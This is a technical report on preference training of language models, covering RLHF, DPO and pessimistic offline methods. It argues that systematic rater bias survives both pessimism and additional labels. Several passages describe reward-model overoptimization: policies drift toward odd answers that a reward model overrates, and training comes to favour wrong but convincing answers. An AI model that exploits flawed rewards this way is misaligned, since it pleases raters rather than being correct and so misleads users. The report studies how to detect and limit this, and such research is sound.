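# Systematic rater error in preference training, and why pessimistic methods do not remove it

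## How preference training turns human judgments into a reward

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting an AI system using people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chatbot developers apply it after a language model has learned to predict text. They use it because much of what they want from an answer, such as accuracy, helpfulness and tact, is hard to write as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. People can often say which of two answers they prefer even if they could not have written either.

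*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern version of the method on video games and simulated robots. The researchers showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring rule. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some tasks, and the comparisons taught the system just as much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

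### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure starts from a language model already trained on example answers written by people. This model is called the reference policy; in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters and used some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each rater ranked four to nine answers at once, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons.

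Next the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. The number is a score for the answer, and the aim of the fitting is that the scores should predict the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ equal to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

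$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether all the answers were good or all were bad.

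In the last step the policy itself changes. It generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left to run freely, this process tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores highly for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

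$$\text{average learned reward} \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty stops the policy from drifting too far from the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves some variety. The ideal solution is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

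*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses this solution to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), but it learns from the same labels and so picks up any errors in them.

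*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes variants in which another language model, instead of a person, compares the answers. This is much cheaper but introduces that model's own biases. The paper also describes training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. This needs no rater, but it works only for tasks where a check exists, and even then the check usually captures a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

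### True quality, label-implied reward and learned reward

"The reward" can refer to three different quantities, and most of the difficulty with rater error comes from confusing them.

True quality, written $r^*$, is how good an answer really is by the standard the developer cares about, such as correctness. The label-implied reward, $r_L$, is the score for each answer that the raters' choices would reveal if the developer could collect them without limit. The learned reward, $\hat r$, is the reward model's estimate of $r_L$ from the comparisons that the developer did collect. The distance between the learned reward and true quality then splits into two parts:

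$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_L) + (r_L - r^*)$$

The term $\hat r - r_L$ is estimation error, which comes from having finite data. The term $r_L - r^*$ is label bias, $b$, the amount by which raters consistently overvalue or undervalue an answer.

Suppose a question has one correct but curt answer and one wrong but fluent answer, and the correct one is better by one point of true quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for random variation in choices, raters who judged by correctness alone would choose it 73% of the time. The actual raters like fluency and pick the wrong answer 60% of the time, so the label-implied reward puts the wrong answer ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. The developer collects 100 comparisons, and by chance only 55 favour the wrong answer, so the learned reward puts it ahead by 0.2. The estimation error is therefore 0.2 points (0.4 − 0.2),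 and the label bias is 1.4 (1 + 0.4). Ten thousand more comparisons would remove nearly all of the estimation error but none of the label bias. They would make the learned reward worse here, because the small sample happened to understate the raters' mistake.

Rater bias matters only when it differs between answers to the same prompt. If raters overvalue both answers by the same amount, the bias does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions differing only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same trained policy.

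Real choices need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A group of raters may prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) considers the limit of infinite comparisons, with a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. In that limit, the fitted scores still rank answers by how often each would win against a randomly drawn rival, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. So the label-implied reward depends on what raters choose and, when their choices do not fit the formula, on which rival answers they saw. True quality can influence this reward only through the raters.

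The idea of true quality assumes a standard that raters can be right or wrong about. Such a standard exists for whether a program runs, but much less clearly for how blunt a chatbot should be. Halpern and colleagues object that the usual pipeline treats raters with different values as noisy observers of a single truth. This objection is fair for many prompts, but it doesn't apply to the curt and the fluent answer, because raters who prefer the wrong one are mistaken.

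### Random noise and systematic error

Raters make many mistakes, but people usually don't worry much about this because they expect the mistakes to cancel out. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. If raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The majority becomes more reliable because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 60% as the panel grows, and the majority is right whenever that share is above half.

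The same arithmetic means that adding raters makes the result worse when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer, a majority vote of 25 raters is wrong about 85% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%, so the best panel is a single person. Reward models usually pool evidence across many prompts rather than take a majority vote on each pair, but the same logic applies. Collecting more labels averages out random label noise, which has no consistent direction, but not systematic evaluator error, which points the same way across raters or repeats.

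| Number of raters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | about 85% | about 15% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

A rater's average accuracy does not determine which column applies, because accuracy varies with the prompt. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three prompts in five, and 30% of the time on the other two, where the wrong answer looks better. Their average is 60%. A very large panel would get nearly all of the ordinary prompts right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it would also be right about 60% of the time, no better than one rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this problem to common causes. Voters who never speak to each other can still share evidence, training and habits of thought, and they make the same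 mistakes when these are misleading.

Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. In Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT project, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On questions with one right answer, two independent raters would agree at that rate if each were right 84% of the time, or if each were wrong 84% of the time.

The early work modelled rater error as noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Such errors pull every choice rate towards one half, which shrinks the measured gap between two answers but cannot reverse it. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this.

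A consistent shift in raters' judgments does not average out, even when it is small. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may push many raters towards emotionally validating answers, though this is a hypothesis and their figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, and that a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance of choosing the validating one has risen by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of choosing that answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. If raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them supply only as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation slows the averaging but does not affect the three-point shift, which would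 remain even with a million independent raters.

Systematic error can also produce consistent labels. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulation with a known true reward, which is a weighted sum of 20 features. One set of labels follows the true reward with random noise added. The other comes from a "teacher" that applies, without noise, weights tilted away from the true ones by a chosen amount in a random direction. The greater the tilt, the more often the teacher's labels contradict the true reward. A developer who judged the two sources by their consistency would wrongly choose the teacher.

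### Coverage

Estimation error can come from comparing unrepresentative answers as well as from having too few labels. Coverage is how well the compared answers represent those that a given policy would produce, and it matters because training changes what the policy produces.

Suppose the reference policy, asked to fix a bug, nearly always edits the faulty function but rewrites the whole file one time in a thousand. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 answers, of which about 20 are rewrites. If the reward model scores those few highly, training may lead the policy to rewrite the file half the time. We would then know almost nothing about how raters judge half of its output. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by dividing the trained policy's probability of giving an answer by the reference policy's, which gives 500 for rewrites.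 The coverage coefficient, $C$, is the average of this ratio over the trained policy's answers. It is about 250 here, and would be 1 if the two policies were identical. The KL penalty limits such drift only on average. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can keep its divergence within a fixed limit and still make some rare answers far more probable.

With 10,000 rewrites in the data, the developer would know quite precisely what raters think of a rewritten file. But if raters fail to notice that rewriting tends to delete a feature elsewhere in the program, better coverage would not correct that error.

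The obvious remedy for thin evidence is to give low scores to answers that the comparisons provide little evidence about, and to prefer a policy that does well even if the doubtful scores turn out to be too high. Researchers call this caution pessimism. Which gap can a pessimistic algorithm close, the one between the learned reward and the label-implied reward, or the one between the label-implied reward and true quality?

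## What pessimistic training guarantees, and on what assumption

Pessimism narrows the gap between the learned reward and the reward implied by the labels. The theorems about pessimism assume that this implied reward equals true quality.

Pessimistic training comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns to make decisions from records of past ones and cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials and online education as settings where free experimentation could harm people. A developer with a fixed set of preference labels has a similar problem, because training will produce answers that nobody has rated and the raters are no longer available to rate them.

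### The algorithm step by step

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general version of the algorithm:

1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary preference training.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of the best one. These functions form the confidence set.
3. Score each policy by its worst case, which is its smallest average lead over a reference policy under any reward function in the set.
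4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case score.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{R}(D)$ for the confidence set that the data $D$ leave standing,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(D)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \Big)$$

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the algorithm needs the reference policy's reward as a baseline. Without it, a reward function could make every policy look bad by lowering all scores equally.

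Suppose the reference policy always gives the same ordinary answer to a prompt, and raters have compared that answer with three alternatives. A slack of 2 in natural-log units keeps every reward function under which the labels are at least 13.5% as probable as they are under the best fit.

| Answer | Comparisons | Share won | Fitted lead over the ordinary answer | Smallest lead in the confidence set |
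|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| B | 100 | 65% | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| C | 10 | 80% | 1.39 | −0.02 |

A greedy method, which takes the fitted rewards at face value, chooses C because it won eight of its ten comparisons. But those comparisons are also compatible with C being slightly worse than the ordinary answer. A pessimistic method that must choose a single answer chooses A, giving up the chance that C is the best of the three in exchange for a more dependable result. If the method may mix answers, it hedges by giving A 90% of the time and B 10%. This mix scores about 0.30 because the two answers share one slack, so a reward function that lowers A's reward as far as the slack allows cannot also lower B's.

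Banghua Zhu and colleagues had proposed a pessimistic method earlier in 2023 for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. Zhan and colleagues' version works for any class of reward functions, including neural networks, and recovers the earlier guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

### The guarantee

Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy's answers. The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$, called the comparator, and has the form

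$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi) \times \text{complexity of the reward class}}{n}}$$

with high probability, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. Complexity is roughly the logarithm of the number of reward functions that the developer has to tell apart. For weighted sums of features, it grows with the number of features.

The remaining term is the coverage coefficient, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, write as

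$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts as well. Against the file-rewriting policy, whose coefficient was about 250, 10,000 comparisons give the same bound as 40 would with perfect coverage. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, whatever the coverage.

Zhan and colleagues use a finer measure. For each reward function in the class, they divide its error about the comparator by its error on the answers that raters compared, and they take the largest ratio. This allows for generalisation. If raters judge rewritten files by features that other answers share, the data can be informative about rewrites even though rewrites are rare. The square of this measure replaces $C$ in the bound, and the measure is zero when the comparator is the reference policy. So with high probability the trained policy is at least as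 good as the reference policy, however poorly the data cover everything else.

When raters judge whole answers, it is not enough for the data to cover each part of an answer separately. Zhan and colleagues prove this with essentially the following example: each answer has two halves, each in style 1 or style 2, and the data contain only answers with one half in each style. Whether raters prefer style 1 or style 2, they are indifferent between these mixed answers, so their labels are coin flips. Both styles appear in both positions in the data, yet the developer cannot learn from any number of these labels which style to use throughout.

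The constants can also be large. When one answer wins nearly every comparison, a tiny change in its win rate corresponds to a large change in reward, so the reward gap between the answers is hard to measure. The resulting factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating how many labels are needed.

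### Why only the comparator needs coverage

The only coverage coefficient in the bound is the comparator's. If the data cover one good policy well, the trained policy will be nearly as good, even if the data barely cover thousands of other policies.

A greedy method has no such protection in general. It picks the policy with the highest fitted reward, so it can choose one whose reward is greatly overestimated. To rule that out, the data have to cover every candidate policy, and the bound then contains the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. Pessimism avoids choosing these overestimated policies because, where the data are thin, some reward function in the confidence set gives the answers low scores, and a policy that relies on those answers ranks lower.

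In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a small example of an ordinary method going wrong. There are three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, in which the rater preferred the best answer to the middle one. The DPO loss is lowest when the middle answer has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time therefore fits the data perfectly, even though no rater ever saw that answer.

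The guarantee depends on the raters' choices coming from some set of scores. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), no algorithm can succeed with coverage of the comparator alone.

### How practical methods build in caution

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. They sketch an approximation that trains the policy and the reward function against each other, but they do not test it. Later methods are designed to require less computation.

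**Chi-squared preference optimization.** Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient up to a constant. The policy in effect maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, C(\pi)$$

For the file-rewriting policy, the KL divergence is only about 2.8 because of the logarithm, while $C$ is 250. The KL penalty also allows much larger changes to the policy than the chi-squared penalty does. If the range of rewards is ten times $\beta$, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before, while the limit under the chi-squared penalty is on the order of eleven times.

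The new method changes a single line of DPO's code. It replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. The logarithm stays because the derivation that lets DPO skip the reward model depends on it. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the form given above for this method, with realistic classes of policy. But the best value of $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which the developer does not know, and they offer no way to find that value from the data. With a default $\beta$, a guarantee still holds, but the bound grows with $C$ instead of its square root, which makes it about 16 times larger when $C$ is 250.

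**An added supervised loss.** Liu and colleagues modify DPO differently. They start with a policy trained against an adversarial reward function, which is chosen to give the policy a low score but is penalized for every departure from the labels. This penalty replaces the hard boundary of the confidence set. They then show that, under certain conditions, adding a second term to the DPO loss solves this training problem. The term rewards the policy for imitating a baseline, which in their experiments was the set of answers that raters preferred. Many developers already used a similar loss because it seemed to help. In the three-answer example, the added term pushes the policy towards the best answer and away from the one nobody saw.

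Researchers disagree about whether the added loss is enough. The derivation swaps the order of choosing the policy and choosing the adversary's reward function, which is valid only if the reward class is "convex-like". Roughly, for any two reward functions in the class, there must be a third that serves the adversary at least as well as a blend of the two. Weighted sums of features meet this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because there may be no network of that size that outputs the average of two others. Huang and colleagues call the condition unrealistic for language models and prove that without it the combined loss can fail to provide the guarantee.

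The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues state the condition, and their theorem holds when it is met. But I would not count the theorem as a guarantee for the models people train in practice. The loss may still help, since Liu and colleagues report that it beat plain DPO on two chat models with seven billion parameters.

**Pessimistic reward models.** Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic and leave the policy's training unchanged. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first train a reward model in the usual way. They then repeatedly draw 64 answers to a prompt, take the one the reward model scores highest, and train the model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer while still predicting the raters' choices. This removes the advantage of answers that score highly without support from the data.

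The researchers tested this on summarising online posts, with models of one billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the resulting summaries were better than human-written ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. This is good evidence that the retraining removed most of the spurious high scores, but weaker evidence that pessimism produces better models, because the ordinary method with its usual penalty scored within a percentage point of the pessimistic one. In the same test, DPO scored 38.8%, chi-squared preference optimization 39.2% and the added supervised loss 34.0%. Apart from the lower score for the supervised loss, these differences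 are small, and the results come from researchers promoting a rival method.

A developer can also apply pessimism after training, during best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N produces more good answers, but also more odd ones that the reward model overrates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and use its prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers, as the penalty.

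On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best N and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3% at N = 512, so most of the gain came from avoiding strange answers. On a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, on which the researchers had not trained the small network, choosing by familiarity alone was by far the most accurate method at N = 512, with 22.1% against 11.0% for the reward model with the penalty and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

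These results measure correctness directly, unlike most work on pessimism. But they do not separate the reward model's estimation errors from any bias it learned from its raters. The penalty depends only on how unusual an answer looks, and the supporting theorem covers a simplified linear setting.

### When greedy training is enough

Pessimism is not always necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a developer can fit the reward and compute the best policy under the usual KL penalty, without a pessimistic adjustment. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value then grows as $1/\varepsilon$, the same rate that earlier researchers had obtained with pessimism. Without the KL penalty, the classical rate is $1/\varepsilon^2$.

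The reason is that the penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function gives each answer a probability between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate policy to some degree, which a greedy method requires.

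The theorem bounds performance on the KL-penalised objective, not on reward alone. It assumes that the true reward belongs to the class the developer fits and that the data cover the reference policy. The required number of comparisons contains the factor $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which increases more than 600-million-fold when $\eta$ rises from 1 to 10. The accompanying experiments are small simulations with six possible actions and $\eta = 1$, and they collect new labels as they run.

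This does not contradict Huang and colleagues, who measure reward without the KL penalty and are concerned with policies that move far from the reference. A strong penalty already makes training cautious, while under a weak one the theorem still holds but requires an impractically large amount of data.

### Where true quality enters the proof

The papers write $r^*$ for the reward function that generates the labels. This report calls it the label-implied reward, $r_L$, which makes Zhan and colleagues' proof easier to interpret. Let $L(\pi; r)$ be a policy's average lead over the reference policy under reward function $r$, and let $W(\pi)$ be its smallest lead across the confidence set.

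The proof begins by showing that $r_L$ is almost certainly in the confidence set. Take any rival reward function $r$, and consider how probable it makes a label $o$ compared with how probable $r_L$ makes it. Raters generate the labels according to $r_L$, so on average this ratio is

$$\sum_o P_{r_L}(o) \, \frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r_L}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1$$

For $n$ independent labels, the product of the ratios also averages one. A quantity that is never negative and averages one exceeds $K$ with probability at most $1/K$, so another candidate will rarely seem to explain the labels much better than the function that produced them. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, $K = 20{,}000$ is enough, so a slack of $\log 20{,}000$, or about 9.9, keeps $r_L$ in the set at least 95% of the time. Zhan and colleagues extend the argument to infinite classes by grouping functions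 that make nearly the same predictions.

The next step uses the way the algorithm chose its policy:

$$L(\hat\pi; r_L) \;\ge\; W(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; W(\pi)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $r_L$ is in the set, so the trained policy's lead under $r_L$ cannot be smaller than its worst case. The right-hand one holds because the algorithm picked the policy with the highest worst case. It follows that the trained policy's shortfall against the comparator is at most

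$$L(\pi; r_L) - W(\pi)$$

The trained policy has dropped out of this expression, which is why its own coverage does not matter.

It remains to bound how much $r_L$ and the harshest reward function in the set disagree about the comparator. Both explain the labels well, so they can differ only by order $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$ on the kinds of answer that raters compared. The coverage coefficient converts this into a limit on how much they can differ on the comparator's answers, which gives the guarantee.

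The proof uses the raters' reward function, $r_L$, in two places. In the opening calculation, $P_{r_L}$ cancels because the function that generates the labels is also in the denominator. If the denominator held true quality and the raters judged by something else, the average would no longer have to be one, and the argument would not show that true quality stays in the confidence set. The conclusion also depends on the raters' function, because the proof bounds the shortfall in $r_L$.

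All the guarantees above for training from preference labels have this structure. Huang and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with an unknown reward $r^*$, and define a policy's performance as its average $r^*$. Liu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues do the same, except that Wu and colleagues add the KL penalty. Measuring performance by $r^*$ is only a definition if the aim is to please the raters, but if the aim is correctness, it rests on the substantial assumption that people choose between answers according to how correct they are, apart from random noise. This requires that $r_L$ and true quality differ by at most a constant for each prompt.

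The assumption that raters' choices follow true quality is different from realizability, which the papers state explicitly and which requires the developer's class of reward functions to contain $r^*$. A developer can make realizability more plausible by using a larger network, but this has no effect on whether raters' choices follow true quality.

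## Why pessimism does not remove bias in the labels

The guarantee for pessimistic training applies to $r_L$. A short derivation, which uses only the definitions and does not come from a published paper, shows what the guarantee leaves out when the aim is true quality, $r^*$.

### The part of the shortfall that more data does not shrink

Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's answers, $J_L(\pi)$ their average label-implied reward, and $B(\pi)$ their average label bias. Since $b = r_L - r^*$, every policy satisfies $J^*(\pi) = J_L(\pi) - B(\pi)$. Subtracting the trained policy's value from the comparator's gives

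$$J^*(\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi) = \big[J_L(\pi) - J_L(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[B(\hat\pi) - B(\pi)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the true shortfall, or how much worse the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is than the comparator $\pi$. The first bracket is the same shortfall measured by the raters' standard. The pessimistic guarantee bounds this term, and with enough data the bound becomes arbitrarily small. The second bracket is the average bias under the trained policy minus the average bias under the comparator. The guarantee does not bound this term, and more labels affect it only by changing which policy the algorithm picks.

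The second bracket can be negative if the trained policy happens to give fewer overvalued answers than the comparator. But training favours answers with a high $r_L$, and overvalued answers have a higher $r_L$ than they should, so the usual worry is that the bracket is positive.

Consider a prompt with two answers. Answer A is correct and has a true quality of 1. Answer B is wrong but convincing, and has a true quality of 0. Raters score B 0.5 points above A. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set $r_L$ to 1 for A and 1.5 for B, which makes the label bias 0 for A and 1.5 for B.

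If the trained policy always gives B and the comparator always gives A, the trained policy is ahead by 0.5 by the raters' standard, $r_L$, so the first bracket is −0.5. The second bracket is 1.5, so the true shortfall is 1. The trained policy gives the wrong answer every time, but the pessimistic guarantee still holds because the policy does not fall short of the comparator in $r_L$.

If raters had overvalued B by 0.8 points instead of 1.5, they would still have put A ahead by 0.2, and an algorithm with enough data would have chosen A. When a prompt has two answers, bias changes the final choice only if it exceeds the true gap between them.

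### How more data leads a cautious algorithm to the wrong answer

Raters who put B ahead by 0.5 choose it 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If they judged by true quality, they would choose it 27% of the time. True quality therefore predicts the labels badly, and its average loss of log-likelihood per comparison, relative to $r_L$, is

$$0.62 \log\frac{0.62}{0.27} + 0.38 \log\frac{0.38}{0.73} \approx 0.27 \text{ nats}$$

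where a nat is one natural-log unit. Suppose that the confidence set keeps every reward function within 5 nats of the best fit. After about 19 comparisons true quality has typically lost more than that, and it drops out of the set. A slack of 9.9 nats, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate reward functions, would keep it in for about 36 comparisons. A somewhat larger slack only postpones this. The loss grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, while a slack designed for random noise typically grows no faster than its logarithm.

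The earlier proof kept $r_L$ in the set because the likelihood ratio of any other reward to $r_L$ averages one. The likelihood ratio of $r_L$ to the true reward instead averages 1.64 per comparison, and its product over 20 comparisons averages about 19,000. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the set, since the labels can make it look very unlikely.

Suppose the reference policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. A new policy's lead over the reference is the increase in its probability of giving B, multiplied by B's lead over A. If the confidence set includes both positive and negative leads for B, any change could make the policy worse, so the pessimistic algorithm stays with the reference policy. Once the set contains only positive leads, the algorithm switches to B.

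| Comparisons | 95% interval for B's lead, if raters split 62–38 | Chance that a greedy algorithm picks B | Chance that the pessimistic algorithm picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.40 to 1.40 | 86% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 99% | 71% |
| 300 | 0.27 to 0.73 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The last two columns allow for chance variation in the labels. The pessimistic algorithm's average true quality is about 0.82 with 20 comparisons, 0.28 with 100 and 0.01 with 300. The algorithm does worse with more data because it learns more accurately what raters think.

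With 20 comparisons, the pessimistic algorithm does much better than the greedy one, but partly by luck. B's true lead is −1, which lies outside the interval. The algorithm keeps A because 20 comparisons are too few to establish that raters prefer B, and because the reference policy favoured A. If the reference policy had favoured B, the same pessimism would have kept B, the worse option, from the start.

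An ensemble of reward models does not avoid this either. Developers sometimes train several models on the same labels and distrust the scores they disagree on. Disagreement is a reasonable measure of estimation error, but with enough data all the models would put B ahead by 0.5. Using different evaluators helps only if their errors differ. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing.

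### Two worlds with the same labels

No algorithm that has only the labels can detect that the raters are wrong, for the following reason.

Raters would choose B over A 62% of the time in either of two cases. In the first, the raters are right and B is better by 0.5. In the second, A is better by 1 and the raters overvalue B by 1.5. Every possible set of labels has the same probability in both cases. Agreement between raters is also the same, and so is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has not seen. The labels therefore cannot determine the sign of the true difference between A and B, however many labels there are. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

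Let $q$ be the overall probability that some algorithm ends up giving B. It must be the same in both worlds because the data are. The algorithm's expected regret, meaning its loss against the better answer, is then

| Rule | Regret if raters are right | Regret if raters are wrong | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always give A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give B half the time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
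| Give B a third of the time | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For any $q$, the two regrets are $0.5(1-q)$ and $q$. Raising $q$ lowers the first and raises the second, and they are equal at $q = 1/3$. So no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/3, even with a billion comparisons. If the leads in the two worlds are $u$ and $v$, the best possible guarantee is $uv/(u+v)$. As data accumulate, both greedy and pessimistic algorithms approach the first row of the table, which has the largest worst-case regret of the four.

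The two worlds may not be equally plausible. Raters are right about most things, and a developer who gives the first world a probability above two thirds does better on average by trusting them. This is often a sensible policy, but the probability has to come from somewhere other than the labels. Restricting the reward model to functions that never rank a wrong answer above a right one also requires information from outside the labels. The restriction would lead the developer to choose A, but only because the developer already knows which answer is wrong.

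*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a milder ambiguity. When raters pay little attention, their choices move towards an even split, so a small reward gap judged carefully can produce the same choice rates as a large gap judged carelessly. For example, a 62% win rate fits a gap of 0.5 at full attention or a gap of 5 at one-tenth attention. Inattention makes the size of a gap unclear but does not reverse its direction, so enough labels would still reveal the better answer at any fixed level of attention above zero. If attention can be arbitrarily low, however, no fixed number of labels guarantees this. Information that raters cannot see creates a further ambiguity, which a later section covers.

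### More raters and more queries

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much extra raters can help. In each of $K$ rounds, a learning algorithm compares its own output with one from a fixed reference policy and receives one label from each of $M$ sources, which could be people, experts or other models. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge, but the gaps may add up to no more than $\omega$ over all rounds.

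They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a total regret below the order of

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\; \omega\right\}$$

Increasing the number of sources from one to 100 makes the first term ten times smaller but does not change the second. In the A/B example, each label's probability of favouring B is too high by about 0.35, so $\omega$ would be about $0.35K$. Regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the algorithm may never stop making the mistake. Its average regret per round can approach zero only if the raters' average error also approaches zero.

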